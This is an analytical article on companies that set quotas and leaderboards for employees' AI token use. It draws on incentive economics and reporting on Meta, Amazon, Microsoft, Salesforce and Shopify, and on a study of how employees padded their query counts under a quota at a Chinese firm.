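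In a 1976 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the related argument that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test. This ruined the test as a measure and took up lesson time that pupils could have spent learning the subject.

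Usage counts make poor targets because anyone can produce a query with almost no effort. They are an extreme case of Goodhart's law, whose popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a little too strong as a general rule, because some measures are hard to raise without doing what the measurer wants. For example, a shop that pays its staff for sales it won't have to refund will mostly get sales.

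Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* blames misdirected effort on whoever designs the reward. Universities hope professors will teach well but promote them for research, so professors sensibly neglect teaching. Kerr thought managers reward the wrong behaviour partly because they are fascinated by objective criteria and overemphasise behaviour that is easy to see. A company that hopes for better work but rewards AI use makes the same mistake, and the reward can fail even if its staff are neither lazy nor dishonest.

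Estimates of time saved can also be gamed, because they depend on how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* quotes a Google employee who described pressure to inflate these estimates. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 individual tasks, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever. This is one unnamed employee's account, but the same incentive would exist in any company that asks its staff how much time AI has saved them.

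Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write. If so, its engineers have little reason to pad their code, and the growth in lines is more informative than the same growth would be at a company that rewarded people for writing more lines.

### What can a quota achieve?

Some quotas aren't harmful even when workers game them. In this invented example, a useful query saves a net 10 minutes, and a padding query, made only to meet the quota, wastes 1 minute. Worker A makes 60 useful queries a month with or without a quota. Worker B could make 30 useful queries a month, but uses the tool only if there is a quota. Both make up any shortfall with padding.

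| Monthly quota per person | Recorded queries | Minutes saved by A | Minutes saved by B | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 100 | 200 | 560 | 230 | 790 |
| 200 | 400 | 460 | 130 | 590 |

The quota of 100 wastes 40 minutes of A's time and 70 of B's, but it gets B to start, and B's 30 useful queries are worth 300 minutes. The quota of 200 doubles the recorded queries but adds no useful ones, and it leaves the pair slightly worse off than with no quota. A manager who saw only the query count would rank the quota of 200 first, the quota of 100 second and no quota last, even though the quota of 200 is the worst of the three policies.

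A lower quota of 30 queries a month would do better still. B would make only useful queries and A would be unaffected, so together they would save 900 minutes with just 90 recorded queries. Above 60, each query added to the quota wastes a minute of each person's time, and above 195 the company would be better off with no quota.

The result also depends on what share of the staff are like B. Compared with no quota, a quota of 100 loses the company 40 minutes for each A and gains it 230 for each B, so there is a net gain if at least 15% of the staff are like B. With a quota of 200, there is a net gain only if more than 52% are. The quotas are the medical-device firm's two targets, but the minutes are made up and aren't evidence about its results.

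The example leaves out people who have no use for the tool and would lose up to 200 minutes a month under the higher quota. It also leaves out learning, which could favour a temporary quota. If B keeps using the tool voluntarily after a month of compulsory use, the company can drop the quota and keep the full 900 minutes.

### Effort drawn from other work

Padding usage counts wastes a little time, but a target can do more damage if it draws effort away from work that nobody counts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in an economic model of jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

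In a simple version, an employee divides effort between making queries, which the firm can count, and checking the answers, which it can't. Suppose the employee finds both equally tiring and cares about the total effort, not how it is divided. If the firm pays a small bonus for queries, the employee can earn more by moving an hour from checking to querying, with no extra effort. So the employee stops checking altogether, however small the bonus. If unchecked answers are worthless, the bonus makes the work worthless. Without a bonus, the employee has no reason to prefer either task and will do the mix the firm asks for. This assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary, as Holmström and Milgrom thought many would.

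Tasks usually compete less completely than this. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus for the counted task is proportional to

(value of a little more counted work) − (value of the uncounted work it displaces)

If the second quantity is larger, the firm should discourage the counted task, even though that task is useful in itself. The bonus should also be smaller when the count is noisy, because employees dislike having their pay depend on luck.

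How much this matters for AI depends on the target. A target of a hundred short queries a month displaces very little other work. A high token target is more likely to change which projects people choose, since some work suits agents and some doesn't. The Google employee told 404 Media that AI projects got priority, everything else was pushed back, and a testing project he was due to work on was cancelled. Managers might have good reasons for those priorities, but testing is the kind of work the model predicts will suffer, because its value lies mostly in preventing faults, and prevented faults are hard to count.

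George Baker, another economist, asked in 1992 how strong an incentive should be when the firm can't measure what it values and has to reward something else. He concluded that the incentive should be weaker when actions that raise the measure do less to raise what the firm values.

In a small invented example, an employee can put effort *u* into useful queries and effort *p* into padding, at a personal cost of ½*u*² + ½*p*². Useful effort is worth 3 per unit to the firm and padding is worth nothing. If the firm could pay for useful effort alone, the best reward would be 3 per unit. The employee would choose *u* = 3, producing value of 9 at a cost of 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5. But if the log counts both kinds of effort alike, a reward of *b* per unit leads the employee to put *b* into each. The value is then 3*b* and the cost is *b*², so the net gain is largest at *b* = 1.5, where it is 2.25.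 Padding therefore halves both the best reward and the gain. If the firm kept the reward at 3, the net gain would be zero, because the padding would cost 4.5 and cancel the gain from useful work.

So under Baker's analysis, a firm can still reward usage, but only weakly, because usage is a poor measure. For example, a manager might discuss AI use with an employee but not use it to decide promotions. The firm can use stronger incentives if it first finds a better measure.

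### Hidden use

Usage counts can also be too low. Copilot's active-user count covers only actions in Microsoft's own products, so it misses an employee who does the same work with another company's chatbot on a personal account. Coverage within those products has also changed. By 2026, Microsoft was also showing customers how employees without a Copilot licence used its basic chat tool.

People may also avoid AI, or hide that they use it, because they worry about how it looks. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* did so when an evaluator was watching. For this study, David Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork in July 2025 for a 30-minute job categorising images, which paid $10. For each image they gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's assessment would guide which 30% of the workers were invited back at double the pay.

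Almog randomly varied whether the specialist saw only a worker's final accuracy or also how often the worker had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same job with the same AI assistance, so they had no official reason to hide their reliance on AI.

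Even so, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they turned down good advice more often. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at judging when to follow the AI.

Telling workers that the specialist had been assured of their strong track record made no difference. To find out what they feared, Almog let them choose which quality their public feedback on Upwork would highlight. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average. The fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, and they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly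 more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

The experiment found that people used AI less, rather than using it as much as before and hiding it. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their AI use, so both probably happen. The experiment's task was also narrow, with workers accepting or rejecting recommendations rather than writing or programming with a chatbot.

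In a company that demands AI use, being watched could encourage employees to use it, since relying on AI might look adaptable instead of unsure. A mandate might do some good by making AI use respectable. But employees may still feel that their reputation depends on their own judgement in the work that matters most to them. They could meet the quota with trivial queries they are happy for a manager to see, and avoid the tool or use a private account for the difficult work where it would help most.

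## What happened when technology companies ranked staff by AI use?

In 2025, Shopify built the earliest token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. By the following spring, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had their own rankings or dashboards, and employees at all four told journalists that people were inflating their usage figures. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have since told engineers that using more AI is not the goal.

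Most of what outsiders know about these rankings comes from journalists who saw internal pages or spoke to anonymous employees. The companies' statements are brief and sometimes conflict with employees' accounts.

### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that their "AI-driven impact" would count in performance reviews from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). Read literally, this rewards results, so an engineer who got a lot done with little AI should do well. But Meta's performance system also tracked token use and AI-assisted coding, among hundreds of other metrics, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Tokens may have carried little weight, but some employees came to equate high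 token use with a good rating. Good ratings mattered because in January Meta had introduced bonuses of more than 200% for its highest performers.

A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Session Immortal". The Information revealed the leaderboard on 6 April 2026 and reported that staff had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user had used 281 billion. Ege Erdil put the use of one agent running continuously at about 700 million tokens a week, and at that rate it would take more than 90 such agents to reach the top user's total in 30 days.

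The board went offline within days, and accounts differ on who closed it and why. According to a notice on the page, it closed because its data had leaked. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down and that the company "did not request this action". Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash on social media, and guessed that the company had realised how much waste the board was causing. Munis wrote that the board closed two days after the story broke, but Gergely confirmed the closure after one day. Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* puts the closure in late May, which must be wrong, because Munis had already reported it on 9 April.

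Closing Claudeonomics didn't stop Meta counting tokens. The company had a separate, official dashboard for its software engineers.

### What did 60 trillion tokens cost?

Gergely estimated that Meta's 30 days of use would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's prices, which is about $15 per million tokens. Munis estimated that the top user's tokens would have cost $1.4 million at $5 per million, the rate for the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million.

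Neither figure includes discounts. Much of the text that agents process is their own history, sent again, and AI companies commonly charge far less for re-sent text that they have stored in a cache. (Another leaderboard title, "Cache Wizard", presumably refers to this.) The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that 80% of the tokens were re-sent text charged at a tenth of the usual price.

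| Assumption | Average price per million tokens | Notional bill for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely's estimate | About $15 | About $900 million |
| Munis's price for every token | $5 | About $300 million |
| $5, with the invented discount | $1.40 | About $84 million |

Meta's actual bill also depends on the terms it negotiated and on how much text the models generated, since suppliers charge more for output than for input. Gergely thought the bill could still exceed $100 million. A later count of 73.7 trillion tokens, reported by The Information and cited in The State of AI, would raise every figure in the table by about a fifth.

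### Layoffs and a change of policy at Meta

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, tried to discourage waste that April. In a memo, he warned employees against using AI tools just to be seen using them and said token use alone didn't measure impact, according to The State of AI. A June memo to about 6,000 employees described a system that would track spending in real time, set budgets and limit token use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

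Between the two memos, Meta said it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued. *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes their complaint, which alleges that Meta chose people for dismissal with the help of internal AI systems, keystroke monitoring and "AI-token-usage dashboards". All 26 had taken protected leave. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports their argument that nobody can build up scores on these measures while on medical or family leave, and that Meta made no allowance for this. An employee who spent three of the past six months on leave, and used AI as much as everyone else while at work, would show half as many tokens.

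Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs while the dispute went to private arbitration, because the workers hadn't shown that losing their jobs would do them "irreparable harm", as Wiessner reported for Reuters. He also wrote that the claims were hard to prove because the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened", in a ruling quoted in a Reuters analysis that Euronext carried. In August he said the record so far didn't persuade him that they were likely to win, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026). The claim that anyone at Meta lost a job because of token counts remains an allegation, and no one has established that the dashboards in the complaint included Claudeonomics.

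On 1 September two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to judge their impact. They said managers should instead look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty and scope of the problems. By then, AI agents were reportedly helping with 93% of Meta's code changes. That rate had little room to rise, so Meta gave up little by dropping adoption as a criterion.

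Employees told WIRED that they were relieved. At the same time, Meta was encouraging but not requiring them to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that reportedly uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. This does not have to be the contradiction that Pearl (2026) describes in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, because a company can ask its staff to test a product without scoring them on how much they use it.

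### Amazon

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In spring 2026 it also began widely releasing MeshClaw, an internal tool that lets employees create agents that connect to workplace software and carry out tasks for them. On 12 May the Financial Times reported that some employees said colleagues were giving MeshClaw unnecessary work to raise their token counts. The story also ran in Ars Technica as *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026).

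Amazon had told staff that token figures would not affect their performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching the figures anyway, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Such a promise removes the incentive to inflate usage only if employees believe it, which is difficult when the figures are on display.

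KiroRank was a leaderboard that scored Amazon employees on their activity in Kiro, the company's platform for developers. Amazon shut it down on 29 May and gave more than one explanation. It officially announced that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a group of employees had created it as an informal tracker, and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that it had begun with good intentions but created extra costs, and told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

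Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and expense. Some admitted to cheating, and one said they did it after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. These explanations could all be true, since a leaderboard can get people to try a tool and then become a waste of money.

Amazon began tracking "normalized deployments" instead of token counts. The Decoder describes these as AI-generated code that is useful, and the Miami Herald describes them as AI-assisted code that ships. Shipped code is easier to count than useful code, but it is a lower standard because companies often ship code that proves useless.

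Amazon explained its thinking more fully in a memo to its software engineers, published on 27 October. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer in Amazon's retail business, wrote that it is best to judge people by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Teams had therefore sometimes relied on token use, tool adoption or counts of code changes. Terkowitz called these metrics "deeply flawed" and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

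Amazon hasn't given up usage metrics, however. Terkowitz wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expected this to continue for some time. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the memo encourages managers to compare team members at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, and to find out why the first group uses AI so little and whether the second group's output is rising with its usage. Engineers who have found that AI doesn't help with a job should document why, which Terkowitz calls "a finding, not a failing".

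This is a sensible way to use a flawed measure, because managers use the number only as a reason to ask a question. But an engineer near the 10th percentile may run a few pointless agents rather than explain a low figure to a manager, especially at a company that has already had a leaderboard. Under the memo, the company relies on engineers' sense of ownership to prevent that.

### Microsoft and Salesforce

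According to Gergely, Microsoft has had an internal dashboard of its heaviest token users since January 2026 to promote experimentation. Some of its most senior engineers were in the top five and vice presidents were in the top 20, although few of them had been writing much code. Agents might have let busy people start building things again. Senior people might also have felt they ought to set an example, and a token ranking can't distinguish the two explanations.

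A fairly new engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they padded their usage because they feared for their job and didn't want managers to see them as someone who "uses too little AI". They didn't care about reaching the leaderboard. Microsoft could end the prizes for heavy use without removing that fear.

An engineer at Salesforce described a small program on employees' Macs that showed their own spending on AI tools, updated every 15 minutes, beside the minimum the company expected. The minimum was then $100 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $70 for the code editor Cursor. The monthly maximums were $250 and $170, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and some engineering groups had recently removed them. A separate web page let anyone look up a colleague's spending.

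A different Salesforce dashboard ranked executives and the teams under them by how many people had earned badges for AI training. 404 Media's *Salesforce’s Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies* reports that around 30% of employees had earned the lowest badge that year and under 10% the highest. An anonymous employee said everyone knew that AI use already affected performance ratings or soon would. A company spokesperson told 404 Media on background that the boards weren't meant to encourage competition and weren't related to performance, then declined to give an official statement.

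The same dashboards showed that use of Agentforce, the platform Salesforce sells to other companies for building AI agents, had fallen by more than 60% on various teams. Use of the company's Slackbot was much higher. The usage count doesn't show why people stopped using Agentforce. But it is useful here, because a fall that steep at the company that makes the product is worth investigating.

### How did employees pad their use?

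All the accounts in this table are anonymous. The Amazon row comes from the Financial Times, and the rest are from Gergely's interviews.

| What people did | Company | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and waited about ten times as long for the answer | Microsoft | An engineer who did it |
| Had AI prototype a feature they never intended to build, then threw it away | Microsoft | The same engineer |
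| Gave an agent jobs that were much faster by hand, and watched it fail | Microsoft | The same engineer |
| Asked for whole products that had nothing to do with their work | Salesforce | An engineer, about developers there |
| Looked up colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average | Salesforce | The same engineer |
| Ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result | Meta | Engineers, about developers there |
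| Automated unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw | Amazon | Employees, about colleagues |

The first-hand admissions, including those that Amazon employees made to 404 Media, are the strongest evidence here, because people gain little by falsely admitting that they wasted time. They show that gaming happened but not how common it was, because reporters were looking for people who padded their usage, and people who used AI normally had no story to offer. Logs are better evidence of how common it was. At the medical-device firm, for example, they showed that most of the queries that disappeared under a lower quota were repeats or unrelated to work.

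Aiming to spend slightly more than average on AI is harmless when one person does it, but can drive up everyone's spending when many do. If everybody aimed for 5% more than last month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if nobody found a new use for AI.

Padding could also damage the product. A developer at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages, as if the person responsible had cared more about the amount of code than its quality. This is one person's reading of a few incidents. Meta could have checked for waste fairly easily. Employees could read each other's prompts, and engineers said the top users' prompts were clearly for throwaway work.

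### The case for heavy use

Some executives think heavy spending on tokens is a bargain. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he could imagine giving every engineer an annual token budget worth about half their base pay. Days later he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Huang has an interest in this view because Nvidia's chips process a large share of the world's tokens, and Munis notes that he didn't explain why the figure should be half. Bosworth said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. He called this "easy money" and said there should be "no limit" on it.

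If Bosworth's estimate is right, the spending pays for itself. An engineer whose tokens cost as much as their salary costs the company twice as much, so their output has to at least double. At Huang's ratio, it has to rise by only half. But Bosworth was describing only his best engineer, and he estimated the gain himself. His example is a good reason not to restrict that engineer, but it doesn't justify ranking 85,000 people by tokens. Bosworth himself rejected token use as a measure of impact in his April memo.

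Another defence of leaderboards is that they get people to experiment. Bergmann describes tokenmaxxing as an attempt to crowdsource a company's best uses of AI. With thousands of employees trying things, a few may discover something that everyone else can copy, and all of them get practice. But this works only if somebody notices the discoveries, and a token ranking doesn't identify them.

A long-serving Meta engineer suggested another explanation to Gergely, which is that Meta wanted more usage because it could train its own coding models on the records of what people asked coding agents and what the agents did. The engineer was guessing, and acknowledged that nobody at Meta had said this aloud. The guess is at least plausible, because later in April it emerged that Meta planned to train AI on employees' keystrokes, a programme it has since paused. If the guess is right, even wasteful sessions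 gave Meta some training data, though records of people pretending to build things are probably poor material for training.

### What did Shopify do differently?

Shopify wanted heavy use as well, and its chief executive had added AI use to performance reviews in a 2025 memo. In June 2025 its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company celebrated the people who used the most tokens, provided they were doing great work with them. If someone was spending $1,000 a month on Cursor, he wanted to see why.

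Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing for the top spot. It also added automatic cut-offs, which suspend a person's access if their spending jumps within a day. Anyone who meant to spend that much can renew their access at once, but a runaway agent stays cut off. Thawar said the cut-offs had also exposed bugs in Shopify's systems. He continued to ask the biggest spenders what they were building, but found it more informative to look for people with the highest cost per token, because they tended to be doing in-depth work.

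Gergely thinks this worked because people would have been embarrassed to explain padded usage. That seems right for those near the top of the dashboard. Thawar's questions would probably not have caught the Microsoft engineer, or the Salesforce developers who aimed just above average, because they all wanted figures that wouldn't stand out. The evidence for Shopify's success comes mostly from Thawar, and no Shopify employees have anonymously described their experience of the dashboard, as employees at the other companies did.

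In September 2026 Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create more work for the colleagues who have to review them. Monitoring spending won't prevent these, because people can produce them without trying to raise their token count.

### From targets to caps

Companies changed these policies more because of cost than embarrassment. Large companies generally pay AI suppliers for every token on top of subscription fees, and The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's newest model, Fable, cost twice as much as its predecessor, Opus. Uber had used up its annual budget for certain AI coding tools by April, according to the Miami Herald, so it was spending at about three times the planned rate. The State of AI reports that the budget was for Anthropic's tools and that the software company ServiceNow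 had the same experience. According to Axios, one company, which it didn't name, had set no limits on how much its employees could use Claude and ran up a $500 million bill in a single month without meaning to.

Uber's overspent budget is not evidence of padding, because its engineers may have found the tools more useful than anyone expected when the company set the budget. It is more worrying that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear relationship between higher spending on AI and the delivery of successful products. His remark is an executive's impression of a few months' work, and products take longer than that to succeed, but it does address outcomes, which none of the leaderboards recorded.

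Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences across one of its divisions in May, citing cost, and moved the engineers to a tool from its subsidiary GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that the company later set budget limits on engineers' AI use and told them that maximising AI use was not its goal. "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI," Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating agency Moody's told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in an article about companies' growing restraint.

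A spending cap limits how much padding can cost, but it doesn't remove the reason to pad. Salesforce had both minimums and maximums, and an employee there could waste $170 a month without coming near the maximum. A cap can also do harm, because the people with the best uses for the tool may reach it first. Shopify's cut-off avoids this by letting people continue once they confirm that they meant to spend the money.

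Employers who don't pay for the tokens have no bill to make them limit AI use. *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), a 虎嗅网 commentary on Chinese technology companies, relays a friend's account of firms where staff who want to keep up with AI buy their own subscriptions, for as much as 2,000 yuan a month. If this second-hand account is accurate, those employees are paying to show that they use AI.

### Does padded use inflate the demand for AI?

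Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were investing heavily in the technology they encouraged their employees to use. Together with Google's parent company, Alphabet, they were on course to spend close to $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and such companies were telling investors that they were using AI chips as soon as they could install them. If some of that use came from employees running agents on needless tasks, demand was weaker than it looked.

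Gil Luria, the analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at more than $70 billion a year in May 2026. If Meta had used tokens at the Claudeonomics rate for a full year and bought them all from those two companies, its bill would have been about 16% of that revenue at $15 per million tokens, 5% at $5, and 1.5% with the hypothetical discount. Only part of this use was padding, and Meta also bought tokens from Google, so at the more realistic prices, padding at Meta could account for at most a few percent of the two companies' revenue. Employees at other companies were padding too, and nobody has published a total.

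Luria was concerned about "circular activity", in which large technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers, and thought rewarding employees for heavy AI use didn't sound healthy. But he regarded the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as "real economic activity", from consumers and businesses paying for access. He didn't think the large technology companies contributed a larger share of it than one would expect of firms that employ so many programmers.

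Padding probably distorts token counts more than revenue, because a long, aimless agent run consists largely of re-sent text, which is billed at a low price. It can also mislead a company about how much computing capacity it needs. Amazon's employees raised its computing costs and kept its servers busy by running pointless agents, and busy servers can seem like a reason to build more. Suppliers do earn revenue from padding, but a customer can end it with one memo, so it is a poor basis for forecasting how many data centres the world will need.

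## How much of the AI use under a quota is real?

To work out how much AI use is padding, researchers need usage logs and preferably the text of the queries. The Chinese medical-device firm gave Gong and colleagues both for every query its non-production staff sent to its AI assistant between March and December 2025. During that period, the firm replaced voluntary use with a quota of 200 queries a month, then lowered it to 100.

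The penalties were mild. Staff who missed the target got a formal warning the first time, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a case study of the same firm, adds that only people who sent fewer than 180 queries got warnings.

### Who started using the assistant?

The share of staff who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% at the end of March, when the quota began, to 59.1% at the end of June. Most of the newcomers started in April (31.2% of staff), and another 9.1% of staff started in May.

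The quota applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many of these people would have tried the assistant anyway. Some surely would have. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) reports that the number of generative AI users in China rose by 266 million in the first half of that year. If a further 14.8% of the firm's staff had tried the assistant each month without a quota, 59.2% would have done so by the end of June, which is almost exactly the actual figure.

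That steady pace is unlikely, though, because the keenest people usually try a new tool first and the rest follow more slowly. April's figure was also double March's, and first use jumped as soon as the quota began. The quota very probably led many people to start who would not have done so that spring, but its share of the 44-point rise is unknown.

The other 41% had not sent any queries after three months of compulsory use. This is the main reason average use was so far below the quota. From March to June, the average was 88 queries per person a month in branches that later lowered the quota and 67 in branches that didn't. These averages include March and everyone who sent nothing. Only 51% of staff in the first group and 39% in the second were active, so the average active person sent roughly 170 queries a month. Most people either took the quota seriously or ignored it. Gong and colleagues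 don't report how many people the firm fined, a number that might explain why so many ignored the quota.

### Stopping at 200

Among people who used the assistant in a given month under the first quota, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Economists call this clustering "bunching". *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews how researchers use it to study responses to taxes and other rules, including "notches", where the reward or penalty jumps at a threshold. The firm's quota was a notch because reaching it avoided a penalty and going beyond it earned nothing. If people had used the assistant only when they had a question, some would have sent 140 queries and others 260, and there would be no reason for so many to send exactly 200.

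Queries also bunched suspiciously at the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8%. The spike was at 200 even though the warnings stopped at 180, so people seem to have aimed for the announced number without working out the fewest queries that would avoid a warning.

Bunching at a threshold shows that people are responding to it, but what they do to reach it may still be useful. England required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. The target appears to have saved lives, even though visits were 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the deadline than in any other ten minutes, which looks like gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated that the target cut deaths within 30 days by about 14% among the patients it affected,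 according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

A response to a quota can also be partly real. China gave tax cuts to companies that spent a certain share of their sales on research and development (R&D). *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that companies bunched at the required shares, and that the bunching moved when the government changed the requirements. Some companies did more research and some relabelled ordinary expenses. In the journal version, relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported R&D. Estimating how much AI use is similarly relabelled would require someone to read the queries.

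### Sorting the queries

Gong and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to label each query as clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal or off-task. They gave it the query's text and the employee's position, department and branch, but not the date or the quota in force, so these could not influence the labels. Clearly work-related queries included a question about planning a trial batch on a new production line. Weakly work-related queries, such as a question about US tariffs on China, made up about 3% of the total. Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether air-frying fish destroys its omega-3.

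A query was separately marked as repeated if it exactly matched one the same person had already sent that month. Under the quota of 200, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task.

To check the labels, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries into the same three categories. Gong and colleagues compared the model's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

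κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between the model and the majority of the three people was 0.815. If chance alone would have produced 60% agreement, for example, the model and the majority would have agreed on about 93% of queries. A similar statistic for agreement among the three people was 0.872, so the model did nearly as well as another person would have.

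This check covers what a query was about, but not whether the employee needed the answer. The rules were also lenient. A single term counted as clearly work-related if it belonged to the person's daily work, so a salesperson could have typed in the names of 200 different products without any counting as padding. Only exact copies counted as repeats, so someone who reworded the same question each time would not have been flagged either.

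Some errors go the other way. People sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer, although at this firm the repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline. People also use workplace AI for personal matters even when there is no quota. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 10% of the use of Microsoft's Copilot Chat is personal. Its measure is different and doesn't count repeats, but it suggests that some of the 31% was ordinary office behaviour.

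### A badly communicated cut

After three months, branches told headquarters that staff found the quota of 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters halved it in July without looking at what staff had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation. As a result, branches switched at different times, and fifteen kept the old quota all year.

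Because branches switched at different times, those still at 200 can serve as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. The estimate would mislead if branches had switched because their AI use was already changing. Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. A branch's size and earlier AI use didn't predict when it switched, and branches had similar trends beforehand. The spike at 200 also persisted in each branch until it switched, which confirms that staff there still thought the old quota applied. With only 42 branches, these tests could miss a moderate difference. Lasting differences between branches would not bias the estimate, but it would be biased if managers who acted promptly on the memo also improved other things in the same month.

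The table gives the estimated effects alongside average use from March to June in the branches that later switched.

| Queries per person a month | Average before the cut | Effect of the lower quota |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 88.2 | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task | 25.4 | −26.0 |
| Work-related and not repeated | 62.9 | −2.7 |
| Work-related and not repeated, with the top score for relevance | 14.7 | +11.5 |

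(The columns can't simply be added, because the effects are relative to what people would have sent later in the year under the old quota, and the averages include March.)

Repeated or off-task queries made up 31% of all queries under the old quota of 200, but about 90% of the queries that disappeared when it ended. Most queries sent under that quota therefore had at least some connection with people's work, but most of the extra queries added by the higher quota did not.

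The 90% figure depends on how it is calculated. It falls to 73% if the calculation allows each branch its own trend over time, and rises to 97% if it leaves out the month in which each branch switched. The effect on work-related queries could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14 a month to a gain of 7, so the firm may have lost some useful queries as well.

The last row of the table suggests that the 31% figure misses some padding. Top-scoring queries were about a specific task, with a concrete product and a particular customer, dataset or constraint. They increased by 11.5 a month while total work-related queries barely changed, so less specific work queries must have fallen by about 14. Some of the queries that disappeared were probably padding on a work topic. Before the cut, 71% of queries in these branches were work-related and not repeated, but only 17% had the top score. General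 questions can be useful, so the true share of real queries is probably somewhere between the two.

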